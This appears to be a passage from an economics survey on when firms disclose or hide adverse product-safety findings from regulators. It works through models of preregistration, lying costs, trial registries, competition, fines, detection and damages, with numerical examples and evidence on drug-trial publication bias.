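Henry reaches the same conclusion more generally. When nobody observes the research effort, the sender does more research, discloses everything it finds, and is strictly worse off. The public may be better off, because the extra research can be worth having, so Henry finds that a law requiring disclosure can reduce welfare. In the example, a duty that every firm obeyed would let the regulator trust a firm that showed no tests, and the number of tests would fall from four to zero. Henry also identifies cases in which the sender withholds evidence, which make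 a duty to disclose more attractive.

In this argument, full disclosure depends on the firm fixing its research plan at the start. A firm that sees each result before deciding whether to run another test can stop at the first favorable one. Felgenhauer points out that the receiver then generally cannot work out how many tests the firm ran, and some bad results stay hidden.

One remedy is preregistration, which requires researchers to describe a study before running it. Felgenhauer models it as a limit of one study, whose result the researcher either reports truthfully or fakes at a cost. In his numerical example, half of all claims are true and each study is right 80% of the time. Without preregistration, the researcher tries up to four times before giving up. Quality, defined as the share of claims that are true and accepted minus the share that are false and accepted, is then 0.204. One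 honestly reported study would raise it to 0.3, but under preregistration this researcher fakes the result if the study fails, and quality drops to zero.

In Felgenhauer's model, preregistration can encourage faking because the researcher dislikes publishing something false. After four failed tests, he is fairly sure that the claim is false and would rather drop it. After one failed test, the claim could still easily be true, so faking troubles him less. More scrupulous researchers don't fake in either case, and preregistration improves their work. A regulator that limits a firm to one registered test should also check the raw data, because the limit gives the firm a new reason to forge a result it could previously have selected.

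### Claims without proof

Some knowledge leaves no document that an outsider could check. An engineer may judge from experience that a weld will hold, but the company can only state that judgement, and the regulator will treat the statement as cheap talk.

A fine for false claims can make a firm's claim of safety credible if a firm with a dangerous product would lose more in expected fines than it would gain from being believed. A fine for silence is a separate penalty, which punishes a firm for leaving information out.

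In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik finds that even when lying has a cost, the sender almost always makes a more favorable claim than it would if the receiver knew the truth. A receiver who expects this inflation can partly correct for it. But at the top of the scale, several types of sender make the same claims, so the receiver cannot tell them apart, however high the cost of lying is. A regulator would therefore have the most trouble interpreting a firm's most reassuring statements.

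In *Regulating Product Communication*, Janssen and Roy (2019) conclude that a low fine for false claims can be worse than no fine. In their model, two competing firms each know whether their own product is of high or low quality, and high quality costs more to make. Buyers see prices and claims, but not quality.

Without a fine, buyers can't rely on firms' claims, so they judge quality by price. A firm with a low-quality product could charge the high price of a better one, and it refrains only if it earns enough without doing so. To earn enough, it has to sell to some buyers even when its rival offers the better product. Those buyers get the inferior product even though the better one is worth the extra cost of making it, a waste that a regulator might hope to remove.

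A moderate fine makes claims of high quality more credible. High-quality firms start paying for advertising or certification, because a credible claim lets them compete harder on price. But the low-quality firm is still strongly tempted to imitate them, so it must still keep some of the customers who would be better served elsewhere. Buyers learn nothing new from the claims, since prices had already revealed quality. Most of the old waste therefore remains, and society also pays for the claims.

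A fine large enough to remove the temptation to lie forces low-quality firms to sell at cost, and a high-quality product takes the market whenever one is available. Such a fine improves welfare only if making a truthful claim costs little. If it costs a lot, Janssen and Roy conclude that having no fine is best. No firm lies in any of these equilibria, so the fine works entirely by changing what buyers would think of a firm that cut its price while claiming high quality. In the model, fiercer competition often lowers the profits of high- and low-quality firms alike, which could explain why an industry might unite to lobby against such fines.

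The result doesn't transfer directly to a dominant firm, because a sole seller has no rival to undercut and a regulator doesn't judge a drug's safety by its price. Janssen and Roy cite two models of a monopolist with different results. Penalties for false claims can fully separate safe products from dangerous ones in Daughety and Reinganum (1997), while in Rhodes and Wilson (2018) good and bad firms may act alike and buyers may be deceived. A more modest lesson probably does apply to a dominant firm. If the fine is too low to make a statement of safety believable, the regulator still has to test the product itself, and the firm may have spent money on the statement without saving anyone work.

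### Proving that there is nothing to show

Public records of research could let a firm prove that it has found nothing. The 2009 paper by Dahm and colleagues compares two kinds of record. A *registry* lists the clinical trials that companies have started. A *results database* contains the results of completed trials, whether good, bad or inconclusive.

The earlier example of 100 products fits the model if every company runs a trial and half of the trials are conclusive. Then 40 companies have proof of safety, 10 have proof of danger, and 50 have inconclusive results. With no public records, only the 40 with proof of safety publish, and the silence belief is two thirds, as before.

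A voluntary registry has no effect, because every company does better by not registering. If a company registers a trial and then publishes nothing, the public's belief is about 0.67. If the company doesn't register and publishes nothing, the public's belief is 0.8, provided the public assumes that unregistered companies have run no trial.

With a compulsory registry, everyone knows that all 100 trials took place. This matters if the public had been unaware of them, but the firm can still report results selectively. Sixty of the trials have no published result. Ten of those found a danger, and the registry doesn't distinguish them from the 50 that were inconclusive.

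A results database lets those 50 companies distinguish themselves from the ten with dangerous products. A company with an inconclusive trial can post its complete results to prove that the trial was inconclusive, which returns the public's belief to 0.8. It wants to do this because otherwise the public will suspect it of hiding something worse. Once the 50 have posted, only the ten companies with dangerous products have not, so the public learns the result of every trial even though posting is voluntary.

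Unraveling occurs again here, in a setting where it had failed because some firms had no information to disclose. Dahm and colleagues (2018) explain the earlier result by noting that the database lets an uninformed firm prove that it has no information.

A company can use a results database to prove that it ran a trial and got no clear answer. A company that never ran a trial has nothing to post, and it can prove this only if a compulsory registry shows that it started none. With a database alone, the public may treat it as if it were hiding a negative result. Dahm and colleagues regard this pressure as useful because it gives companies a reason to run trials. They find that a compulsory registry discourages trials, because a company can then avoid suspicion by showing that it did no research.

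They prefer the database alone only if its readers work out which companies ought to have run a trial. A practising doctor may not notice that a study is missing. If readers don't ask about missing studies, companies have no reason to post inconclusive results, and the database changes nothing. The registry is then necessary because it shows these readers that the trial exists. Participants in Jin and colleagues' laboratory experiments were not suspicious enough of silence, so using both records seems safer, even if companies run fewer trials as a result.

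The scheme also covers only planned research, such as a clinical trial with a protocol, a start date and a first patient. Nobody can publicly register evidence in advance if it arrives unplanned, as a letter from a worried doctor or a pattern in warranty claims does.

### What drug companies published and what they left out

Companies published selectively before the United States required them to post results. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of registered antidepressant trials with the reports in medical journals. Dahm and colleagues report that all but one of the trials the FDA viewed as positive were published. Of the 36 it viewed as negative or questionable, only three were published as such. About half of the trials in the FDA's files were positive, but a doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that more than 90% were.

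Rising and colleagues, also in 2008, examined the efficacy trials in new drug applications that the FDA had approved. Companies or their researchers had published 78% of these trials, and favourable trials were nearly five times as likely to be published as unfavourable ones. The published papers also omitted 47% of the 43 main outcomes in the applications for which the drug showed no statistically significant benefit.

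Companies may not be responsible for the whole gap. Dahm and colleagues note that journals find negative and inconclusive trials less interesting and are less likely to accept them.

In both studies, researchers could measure what was missing because companies had given the FDA trials that doctors and patients never saw. Hiding a result from the regulator carries different risks from hiding it from the public. A company that wants approval has to submit its trials, but for a long time it could keep an unflattering one out of the journals at little risk. These unpublished trials are therefore not adverse findings as the term is used here, which covers only evidence the regulator lacks. They show how companies choose which results to publish when they are free to choose, but not how much companies kept from the FDA.

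The regulator is more vulnerable to omissions after it approves a drug. Dahm and colleagues focus on trials of drugs already on sale. The FDA requires only some of these trials. A company may run others to explore a new use for a drug, and may be the only party that knows the result. Scandals over marketed drugs helped produce the current US law. One involved Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial indicated a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

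That 2007 law, as Ottaviani summarises it, requires sponsors of covered trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and submit results within 12 months of completion. Whether a trial is covered is often arguable. The fine can reach $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which several critics cited by Dahm and colleagues (2018) consider insufficient.

The size of the fine hardly mattered for years because nobody imposed it. Ottaviani wrote in May 2024 that the first cases were under way after a long period without enforcement, and that compliance was still quite poor, though slightly better than before. TranspariMED's *Tell the FDA to finally enforce clinical trial reporting rules*, an undated campaign page supporting a student petition, put the number of trials with missing results at over 4,000. When thousands of trials lack results, many of them presumably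 through neglect, a missing result is weaker evidence that the company has bad news.

The results that sponsors do post show only modest signs of manipulation. Ottaviani, Adda and Decker examined 12,621 p-values from 4,977 drug trials in the US registry. A p-value measures how easily chance alone could have produced a result, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. They found no spike just below 5%, which manipulation would be expected to produce. They did find a jump at that threshold in phase III trials, the large final studies before approval, and small companies accounted for most of it.

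Industry trials also produced more significant results in phase III than in the smaller phase II studies that come before. Selective reporting could explain this, but so could a sensible decision to drop drugs that had done badly. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) separates the trials by whether sponsors registered them in advance, and finds a statistically significant jump at the 5% significance threshold among those they did not. Sponsors who skip preregistration may differ in other ways, so the missing registration need not be the cause. All of these figures exclude trials whose sponsors chose not to post results or forgot to.

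## One dominant seller compared with several

In most of the examples so far, one firm faces the regulator alone. A firm with rivals discloses more in some conditions but not in others, depending mainly on whether it loses more by reporting a finding or by hiding it. Rivals can encourage disclosure because a danger that the firm hides may come out through one of them.

Kartik and colleagues study two senders, such as two firms, that may each have a finding about the same unknown fact. If reporting and hiding are both free, each firm uses the same disclosure threshold as it would alone. If hiding costs more than reporting, each discloses more than it would alone, and if reporting costs more, each discloses less. With a concealment cost, a regulator always gains from hearing a third or fourth firm. With a disclosure cost, an extra firm can leave the regulator better or worse informed.

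### How another source changes the choice

These results depend on how a firm expects further evidence to change the regulator's belief. If a firm has a finding of 0.3 and the regulator's belief is 0.5, the firm expects any new evidence to lower that belief towards 0.3 on average, because the firm thinks 0.3 is closer to the truth.

In the earlier example, findings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the firm has one with probability 0.5. Suppose another source reveals the truth about the product half the time and otherwise provides nothing. This source could be a rival or a university laboratory, since Kartik and colleagues note that their analysis also covers sources that don't act strategically.

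When reporting and hiding are free, the firm's threshold finding is 0.41, which is also the regulator's belief after silence. The firm doesn't expect new evidence to move that belief up or down, so it still hides the worst 41% of its findings.

With a concealment cost of 0.2, a firm alone hides the worst 23% of its findings. For the best finding it hides, the regulator's belief after silence is 0.2 higher than the finding itself, which just offsets the cost of hiding it. A second source removes this advantage half of the time, so the firm then needs a gap of 0.4 to make hiding worthwhile. Few findings are bad enough to create that gap, so the hidden share falls to 7%.

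With a disclosure cost of 0.05, a firm on its own hides the worst 47% of its findings. A firm whose finding is at the threshold for reporting stays silent even though the regulator then believes the finding is slightly worse than it is, because reporting would cost more than it gains. When there is another source, it corrects the regulator's pessimism half of the time, at no cost to the firm. This makes silence more attractive, and the hidden share rises to 52%.

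Kartik and colleagues get this last result even when the two senders want opposite things, so free-riding, in which each firm leaves persuasion to the other, can't explain it.

### When a second voice leaves the regulator worse off

The regulator in the last example is still better informed, because the other source supplies more information than the firm withholds. A second source doesn't always have this effect, as a numerical example by Kartik and colleagues shows. The product initially has a 50% chance of being safe, and a finding can change that to 0%, 30%, 70% or 100%. Each party has a finding 80% of the time, and reporting it costs 0.36. A single party that wants the product on sale reports findings of 70% and 100%. If there is also an opponent that wants the product banned, the first party reports only a finding of 100%, and the opponent reports only a finding of 0%.

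The regulator's average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19 when the opponent is added, compared with 0.25 if the regulator had no information. Raising the cost of reporting to 0.38 can reverse this increase, because there is then an equilibrium in which one party never reports and the other reports as it would alone.

The loss is only about 2%, and it occurs only when the reporting cost is more than a third of what a party would gain by moving the regulator from certainty of danger to certainty of safety. The example proves that adding a second party can do harm, but not that it often does. The results for concealment costs are probably more relevant to product safety, because an enforced duty to report makes hiding a finding more costly than reporting it. Under such a duty, a regulator that can learn from several sellers, rather than depending on one dominant firm, receives findings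 from more sources, and each seller reports more than it would alone.

### Which rival products count

The model assumes that the firms' findings concern one common fact and that their errors are independent. These assumptions fit fairly well when two manufacturers of the same solvent each run their own toxicity studies, but not when two carmakers use different braking systems, because a fault in one system reveals little about the other.

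Independence can also fail because firms may hold the same evidence. Suppose two carmakers buy the same part, and each has a 50% chance of having seen the supplier's test. Kartik and colleagues show that if neither reporting nor hiding costs anything, the pair behave like one firm with a 75% chance of having the finding. In the uniform example, the hidden share falls from 41% to 33%, whereas a rival with independent findings would have left it unchanged.

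The result is different if the other party with access to the same test wants the product banned. When both are silent, the regulator can't tell whether the news is good or bad, so silence hurts the firm less, and the firm now hides the worst 50% of its findings. The regulator still does better in this example, because the opponent reports half of what the firm hides. If the opponent has only a 10% chance of having seen the test, the firm hides the worst 43%. The regulator then usually misses findings between 0.41 and 0.43, which the firm would have reported if it alone had access to the test.

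Kartik and colleagues also assume that profit rises linearly with the regulator's belief. They find that both results about costs can reverse if profit falls very steeply as the belief approaches zero, as it might for a company facing bankruptcy. This is probably because reporting bad news puts a firm close to the steep range, where further bad news from a rival would reduce its profit most. The firm may therefore hide its finding to stay further from that range.

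When a regulator can only permit or forbid sale, a rival source of information can help by giving firms a reason to report good findings. In the earlier example with a line at 0.4, every firm had a finding, but all of them could stay silent and keep selling. Suppose an outside laboratory now tests half of the products, and its test passes 80% of safe products and 20% of dangerous ones. If a silent firm's product fails, the regulator's belief that the product is safe drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the firm loses its permission to sell. A firm with a finding above about 0.73 can prevent this by reporting it.

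Once those firms report, the findings still unreported average 0.36, and the regulator bans any product whose maker has not reported and that nobody else has tested. Firms with findings between 0.4 and 0.73 then have to report too. A sole seller whose product nobody else tests never faces this pressure.

### Parties with opposed interests

A regulator can learn from a firm's silence only if it knows what the firm might be hiding. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine when competition between informed parties can make up for a lack of such knowledge. A decision maker that is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' interests may not need competition, but competition is generally not enough for one that lacks either the sophistication or the knowledge.

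One exception arises when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition between them can then reduce or even eliminate the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and sophistication. If both sides have the same evidence, one of them gains by correcting a naive regulator's error, whichever side the error favors.

Sellers of the same product share an interest in keeping adverse findings from the regulator. If a solvent causes cancer, all its makers lose when the regulator finds out, so a naive regulator, one that can't work out what a missing study means, could hear from five of them and learn no more than from one. It would learn more from the maker of a substitute, an injured worker's lawyer or an environmental group. For such a regulator, the number of sellers matters less than whether anyone with access to the evidence wants it to come out.

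Opponents can also mislead. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) drops the assumption of verifiable evidence and lets each source misstate the facts, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Both sources know the truth, and the receiver chooses between two actions, like a regulator deciding whether to ban a product. When the incumbent is the only source, it tells the truth in clear cases. When the truth is slightly against it or only modestly in its favour, it always makes the same favourable claim.

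The model has many equilibria, so Sanesi and Vaccari use the same rule to choose among them with and without a competitor. Under this rule, a competitor with the opposite bias helps the receiver if lying is costly enough for the competitor, but may help little if it can spread alarm at low cost. As lying becomes more costly for the competitor, the mistakes it causes disappear, while the incumbent still risks being contradicted.

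They also find that a sufficiently sceptical receiver can get almost full information from a monopolist, and may do better with a monopolist than with competing sellers. Milgrom and Roberts likewise conclude that the need for rival sources depends on the receiver, so a regulator that already assumes the worst has less use for such sources.

### What a monopolist tells its buyers

Sellers also disclose information to customers, and competition on price then affects how much they reveal. Levin, Peck and Ye (2005), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, compare two firms that each sell one product with a monopolist that sells both. Qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers also differ in their tastes, and proving a product's quality costs *δ*. Each of the two competing firms hides any quality below

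(√(25 + 216*δ*) − 5) / 3,

while the monopolist reveals its better product whenever that product's quality exceeds

4√(1 + 2*δ*) − 4.

When the disclosure cost is 0.05, the competing firms hide any quality below 0.33. The monopolist reveals the quality of its better product when it is above 0.20, and the quality of its other product when it is above a threshold that rises from 0.21 to 0.32 with the quality of the better one. The monopolist therefore reveals everything the competing firms would, and some worse news. When the cost is between about 0.18 and 0.28, only the monopolist reveals anything.

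The difference comes from pricing. If a competing firm proves that its product is better than buyers thought, the rival cuts its own price, so the firm raises its price by only a third of a unit for each unit of extra perceived quality. The monopolist raises the price of that product by three quarters of a unit and the price of its other product by a quarter, so it keeps the whole benefit.

This model has no regulator and no fine for silence, so it is most relevant to voluntary disclosure. Other models reach different conclusions. Levin and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Stivers in which more competition leads to more disclosure of quality. In a 2003 model by Board, firms know the quality of each other's products, and a firm with a slightly worse product may stay silent to avoid a price war.

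### Disclosing to keep regulation away

A dominant firm may also disclose information because it fears a stricter law. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models firms that compete for an investor's money and choose how accurate to make their reports. A regulator can force full disclosure, but enforcing the rule is costly. The firms mostly disclose just enough to make the rule not worth its cost.

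Suppose full disclosure would be worth $50 million to the public and enforcement would cost $10 million. If a firm volunteers information worth $40 million, the regulator has nothing to gain by enforcing. If enforcement would cost $30 million, the firm only needs to volunteer information worth $20 million. Enforcement may well be expensive for a regulator with no rival products for comparison, and a dominant firm could then deter enforcement with fairly little disclosure.

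With two firms, disclosure by one is sometimes enough to prevent regulation, so each may wait for the other. In risky markets, the firm that discloses less does better. Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest this could be one reason self-regulation fails, and conclude that a single firm is unlikely to fail in this way. But without the threat of regulation, a single firm in their model prefers to reveal nothing precise, because the investor would put all the money into it anyway.

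They also report that when US regulators threatened in the early 1990s to require more disclosure about companies' environmental liabilities, disclosure improved but remained insufficient. Additional regulation followed in 1996.

The model applies better to a general disclosure policy than to a particular adverse finding, because its firms choose how accurate their reports will be before they know the results and keep to that choice whatever they find. In practice, a dominant firm could announce a generous disclosure policy to avoid regulation, then abandon it when a test goes badly.

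### What dominance itself adds

Dominance changes the number of sources of information, what the firm can lose, and how the regulator is likely to react. Some of the effects below follow from theorems, while others are supported only by plausible arguments.

One argument is that a sole seller has more reason than one of several competitors to hide bad news about a whole class of products, such as all solvents of one type, because it has more profit to lose. Suppose the class earns $100 million in profit, all of which would vanish if the danger became known, and a firm that hides the danger faces an expected fine of $30 million. A sole seller would hide the finding, since the profit it protects exceeds the fine. If five equal firms shared the market, each would report the finding, since hiding it would risk $30 million to protect only $20 million.

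The argument is weaker for a fault in a single product. Customers who hear about a fault in one brand can switch to another, but a sole seller's customers must either keep buying or go without, and many will keep buying. A dominant firm may therefore lose a smaller share of its sales than a competitor would, which makes reporting the fault less costly.

Regulators also plausibly hesitate to ban a product that nobody else makes, though this is not a theorem. A ban on the only drug for a disease takes treatment away from every patient who needs it. Suppose a regulator would normally ban a product when its belief falls below 0.4, but would allow a belief as low as 0.2 if the product has no substitute. A sole seller whose finding would bring the belief to 0.3 can then report it and keep selling, so a modest fine for hiding the finding is enough to make the firm report it.

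Without a fine for silence, the regulator's reluctance to ban a sole supplier's product makes silence safer. If the regulator is 90% sure that the firm has a finding, its belief after silence can't fall below 0.24, whatever firms choose to hide. Silence therefore can't lead to a ban if the regulator bans only when its belief is below 0.2, though it still can if the threshold is 0.4. The regulator's dependence on a sole supplier thus encourages the firm to report moderately bad findings when there is a working duty to report, and removes much of the pressure to report when there isn't.

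Theorems that Kartik and colleagues proved for a single firm imply two other effects. First, when more profit depends on the regulator's belief, a fixed fine or reporting cost matters less in comparison, so a firm that mainly fears a fine will hide more, while a firm that mainly dislikes the cost of reporting will disclose more. Second, as in the earlier examples, a firm discloses more when the regulator thinks it more likely to have a finding. Dominant firms have more reason to test, but whether they are known to test more widely is a separate question.

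The table uses the uniform example and starts with a firm in a market where another source reveals the truth half of the time. Each later row adds one of these changes and keeps the earlier ones.

| Firm's position | Findings hidden if hiding costs 0.2 | Findings hidden if reporting costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Another source reveals the truth half of the time | worst 7% | worst 52% |
| No other source | worst 23% | worst 47% |
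| Profit at stake doubles | worst 32% | worst 44% |
| Regulator is 90% sure that the firm has a finding, up from 50% | worst 15% | worst 27% |

If reporting is more expensive than hiding, each step towards dominance makes the firm disclose more. If hiding is more expensive, which is what a duty to report is meant to ensure, losing its rivals and having more profit at stake both make the firm hide more. Only its reputation for testing makes it hide less, and in this example the effect is too small to bring the share of findings it hides back down to 7%.

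That reputation must also cover the particular danger. For evidence that the firm did not plan to collect, such as doctors' letters about a drug already on sale, the third row is a better guide to a dominant firm's behaviour than the fourth.

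## Fines and the chance of being found out

A duty to report changes a firm's behavior only if the firm would lose more than it gains by ignoring the duty. Dahm and colleagues calculate how large the fine has to be. In their model, findings are conclusive and firms publish proof of safety, so the fine matters only to firms with proof of danger.

When a firm in this model stays silent, the agency runs its own test, which detects a dangerous product with probability *d* and never flags a safe one. If the test detects a danger, the agency also learns whether the firm already knew about it. Dahm and colleagues have in mind the FDA searching a production plant for contamination and then trying to establish whether the company knew.

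### The fine that makes a firm report

A firm that reports proof of danger earns nothing from its product. If reporting is otherwise free, the earlier condition for reporting simplifies to

(1 − *d*) × *V*(silence belief) ≤ *d* × *F*.

The silence belief now depends on inspection as well as on the firm's behaviour.

In the example of the 100 products, 80 are safe and half of the firms have a conclusive finding. Let the agency catch one dangerous product in five (*d* = 0.2). If firms always hide bad findings, 60 stay silent, 20 of them with dangerous products. The agency catches four of those 20, which leaves 56 products, 40 of them safe, and a silence belief of 0.71. If firms always report, 50 stay silent, ten of them with dangerous products that they don't know about. The agency catches two, and the silence belief is 40/48, or 0.83. In general the silence belief is

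*q*(1 − *p*) / [1 − *pq* − *d*(1 − *q*)] if the firm always hides, and

*q* / [1 − *d*(1 − *q*)] if it always reports.

To turn these beliefs into fines, let *V* be $100 million times the square of the belief, so a product known to be safe earns $100 million. A silent firm that escapes detection then earns $51 million if the regulator expects firms to hide and $69 million if it expects them to report. At *d* = 0.2 the odds are four to one against detection, so the fine has to be four times the profit to deter silence. Applying this to the two profits gives three regimes.

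If the fine is below $204 million, the firm always hides adverse findings. Even when the regulator expects this and is therefore suspicious of silence, the firm keeps more profit by hiding than it loses to the fine.

If the fine is above $278 million, the firm always reports adverse findings. The regulator therefore takes silence to mean that there is nothing to report. This makes the gain from hiding a finding as large as it can be, but the fine still outweighs that gain.

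Between these limits, it is not stable for every firm to hide its bad findings or for every firm to report them. Take a fine of $240 million, which costs a hiding firm $48 million on average. If the regulator expected every firm to hide, hiding would bring in only $41 million on average, so firms would report. Hiding would bring in $56 million if the regulator expected every firm to report, so firms would hide. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which firms report about 55% of their bad findings, and the average gain from hiding equals the average fine. Managers don't have to choose at random for this to happen, as long as the regulator can't predict which firms will report.

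| | No inspection | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence belief if firms always hide | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Silence belief if firms always report | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Firms always hide below a fine of | any fine | $204 million | $89 million |
| Firms always report above a fine of | none | $278 million | $113 million |

All the fines in the table except one are larger than the $100 million that the product could earn if everyone knew it was safe, so a firm may be unable to pay them. If the agency can collect at most $100 million, it must catch about 43% of dangerous products to get full reporting. A company with several products and years of past profits can pay more, so in this respect a large dominant firm is easier to deter than a small one.

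A regulator that is more certain the firm has a finding can use a smaller fine to get it to start reporting bad ones. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, with *d* at 0.2, reduces the lower limit from $204 million to $44 million, because silence now looks very bad when firms are hiding. The upper limit stays at $278 million, because *p* no longer matters once every informed firm reports. At the higher *p*, a fine of $204 million would get firms to report 89% of their bad findings, but getting them to report the other 11% would still take a fine of $278 million.

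### Why inspection makes silence more profitable

Inspection affects both sides of the reporting condition. It makes the fine more likely, but it also makes a firm's silence more believable when the agency has looked for a danger and found none. Dahm and colleagues call this second effect the *confidence effect*. When firms always hide adverse findings, silence that goes undetected is worth $44 million with no inspection, $51 million at *d* = 0.2 and $59 million at *d* = 0.4.

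In the standard economics of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, a burglar's loot doesn't become more valuable when the police patrol more often. Fines and detection are therefore substitutes, and the cheapest policy is often a very high fine with few patrols. For a firm hiding a danger, better detection makes an undetected silence more valuable, and this confidence effect cancels part of the gain from detection. If an undetected silence had still been worth $51 million at *d* = 0.4, the lower limit would have fallen to $77 million instead of $89 million.

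The effect is small here, but it can be strong enough to reverse the usual result. Dahm and colleagues give an example in which *p* and *q* are both 0.2 and profit rises with the cube of the belief. If a product known to be safe again earns a profit of $100 million, the fine needed for full reporting is $3.7 million when the agency catches half of the dangerous products and $4.3 million when it catches 80%. The higher catch rate cuts the odds of escaping by a factor of four, but it also raises the silence belief from 0.33 to 0.56. Because profit rises with the cube of that belief, undetected silence becomes more than four times as profitable.

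In this example, a fine of $4 million would thus lead firms to report all their bad findings at the lower rate of detection, but only 79% of them at the higher rate. The share of dangerous products that come to light, whether through firms' reports or the agency's own inspections, still rises from 60% to 83%, because the agency finds so many more at the higher rate.

The reversal also requires that people doubt the product and that profit rise steeply with belief. At *q* = 0.8, a 1% rise in the belief would have to raise profit by about 18%. Few markets are that sensitive, but a regulator making a yes-or-no decision is that sensitive at the threshold where its decision changes.

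Suppose the agency lets a product stay on sale, at the full $100 million, only if its belief is at least 0.75. At *d* = 0.2, if every firm hid its bad findings, the agency's belief after silence would be 0.71, and products would come off the market when their firms reported nothing. A firm with a bad finding would then gain nothing by hiding it and would risk a fine, so universal hiding can't last, however small the fine. Doubling the detection rate to *d* = 0.4 raises the belief after silence to 0.77. Products then stay on sale when their firms report nothing, and every firm with a bad finding can go on hiding it as long as the fine is below $150 million.

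The fine needed for full reporting depends on what the agency inspects. Dahm and colleagues also consider an agency that looks only for concealment, as an audit of company files might, and learns nothing about the product itself. A clean audit of an honest firm doesn't make its product look any safer, so the confidence effect is weaker. At *d* = 0.2, the fine needed falls from $278 million to $256 million. But unlike product testing, an audit can't find dangers that the firm has missed. If the agency were equally good at confirming safety and finding danger, the confidence effect would disappear, because a search that found nothing would no longer be evidence of either.

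The model also assumes that the agency fines every firm it catches, but for years the FDA did not do this when companies failed to post trial results. If an agency fines only one offender in ten, the $278 million fine in the example would have to rise to $2.78 billion. Rare fines don't weaken the confidence effect in the same way, because that effect comes from the search, not the punishment. Frequent inspections with few fines therefore make a firm's silence more credible but add little to the firm's risk in staying silent.

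In this model, better detection can lead firms to hide more, but a higher fine never does. A higher fine can, however, give firms less reason to test.

### When the penalty goes to the buyers

In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) finds that a higher penalty reduces disclosure. In his model, the seller of an asset may have an estimate of its value. If he withholds it and an auditor, reporter or investigator later finds out, he must pay the buyers a multiple of their overpayment, which is what they paid minus what they would have paid had he disclosed the estimate. The seller discloses less often if the multiple rises, and also if the chance of detection rises.

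A simplified version shows why. The owner of a company with a single product wants to sell the company, whose value equals the probability *s* that the product is safe. As in the earlier uniform example, *s* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the owner has a finding half the time. Let *k* be the chance of detection times the multiple, which is the share of the overpayment that a dishonest owner expects to pay back.

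An owner whose finding is just below the price of a silent company overcharges the buyers by almost nothing when he hides it. He therefore owes them almost nothing, and damages of this kind don't deter him. An owner with a much worse finding owes a lot, but if *k* is below 1 he still expects to keep part of the overpayment. So every owner whose finding is below the price of a silent company hides it, just as he would without damages.

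The buyers, meanwhile, know that they may get money back. They pay more for a silent company because its price now includes a sort of insurance. The higher price tempts owners with slightly better findings to stay silent too. The disclosure threshold *t* solves

(1 − *k*)*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0,

which gives 0.41 without damages and 0.45 when *k* is one half.

The result depends on who receives the money. If the same payments go to the state, the buyers have no insurance, the silent price doesn't rise, and the threshold stays at 0.41. The penalty still deters no one, because it is proportional to the overpayment, but it no longer does harm. A fixed penalty works whoever receives it, though less well if the buyers do.

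| Expected penalty for hiding | Findings hidden if the state receives it | Findings hidden if buyers receive it |
|---|---|---|
| None | worst 41% | worst 41% |
| Half of the overpayment | worst 41% | worst 45% |
| A fixed 0.2 | worst 23% | worst 26% |

Dye's result requires both damages that fall to zero for the marginal seller and buyers who expect to collect them. Fines for breaking a duty to report normally go to the government, so the result is a poor argument against raising them. It applies better to lawsuits by customers or shareholders. For example, a hospital that expects to recover its losses from the manufacturer has a little less reason to avoid a suspect device.

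In the simplified version, the perverse effect also ends when *k* passes 1, as with triple damages and a 50% chance of detection. Hiding then costs more than the whole overpayment, so the owner reports everything. Choi and Spier (2023) reach a compatible conclusion about firms that raise money from investors. In their model, liability deters entrepreneurs from hiding bad news about wasteful projects, and the best award for society may be more than the investors lost, partly because the investors own part of the firm that pays it.

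### The reply from a model in continuous time

Dye's seller makes one decision, but in *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024), management receives private signals about the firm's value at random times between two compulsory reports. It can be *sparing*, disclosing only signals above a threshold that changes over time, or *candid*, disclosing every signal it receives.

While the market believes that a firm is sparing, each day of silence makes a hidden bad signal more likely, so the firm's value gradually falls. The value holds steady while the market believes that the firm is candid, because silence then doesn't suggest that it is hiding anything. The declining value is also a sparing firm's threshold for disclosure, since management discloses any signal better than what the market already assumes.

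Damages reduce the fall in a firm's value during silence. In the main version of the model, a court sets a charge *c* between 0 and 1, and the value after a period of silence is *c* plus (1 − *c*) times what it would have been without litigation. If a firm's value would have fallen from 1 to 0.6 without litigation, it falls only to 0.68 with a charge of 0.2 and to 0.72 with a charge of 0.3. At the higher charge, management therefore hides signals between 0.6 and 0.72 that it would otherwise have disclosed. Dye's analysis is correct up to this point.

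But a higher charge also makes the management switch sooner from sparing disclosure to candour, after which it discloses even its worst signals. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski compare the disclosure lost before the switch with the disclosure gained by switching sooner. When charges are low, the loss can be larger, depending on how the firm rewards its managers. Above a critical charge the gain is always larger, and above a second critical charge the management is candid from the start.

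The second policy in the model is the standard of *materiality*, which sets how far value must fall before investors can claim for the loss. A higher standard removes some of the buyers' insurance, which lowers a sparing firm's threshold and so increases disclosure. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski conclude that it also makes the firm switch to candour earlier. Their calculations support this only over part of the range, because the switching time first rises and then falls as more claims become eligible.

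The strength of this answer to Dye depends on an assumption about how managers are paid. Managers in the model earn a reward tied to the firm's value during candid periods, minus a penalty for excessive candour. Without such a reward, they would have no obvious reason to switch. The managers of a company with a dangerous drug may well have no bonus that depends on candour, in which case Dye's one-time seller describes them better.

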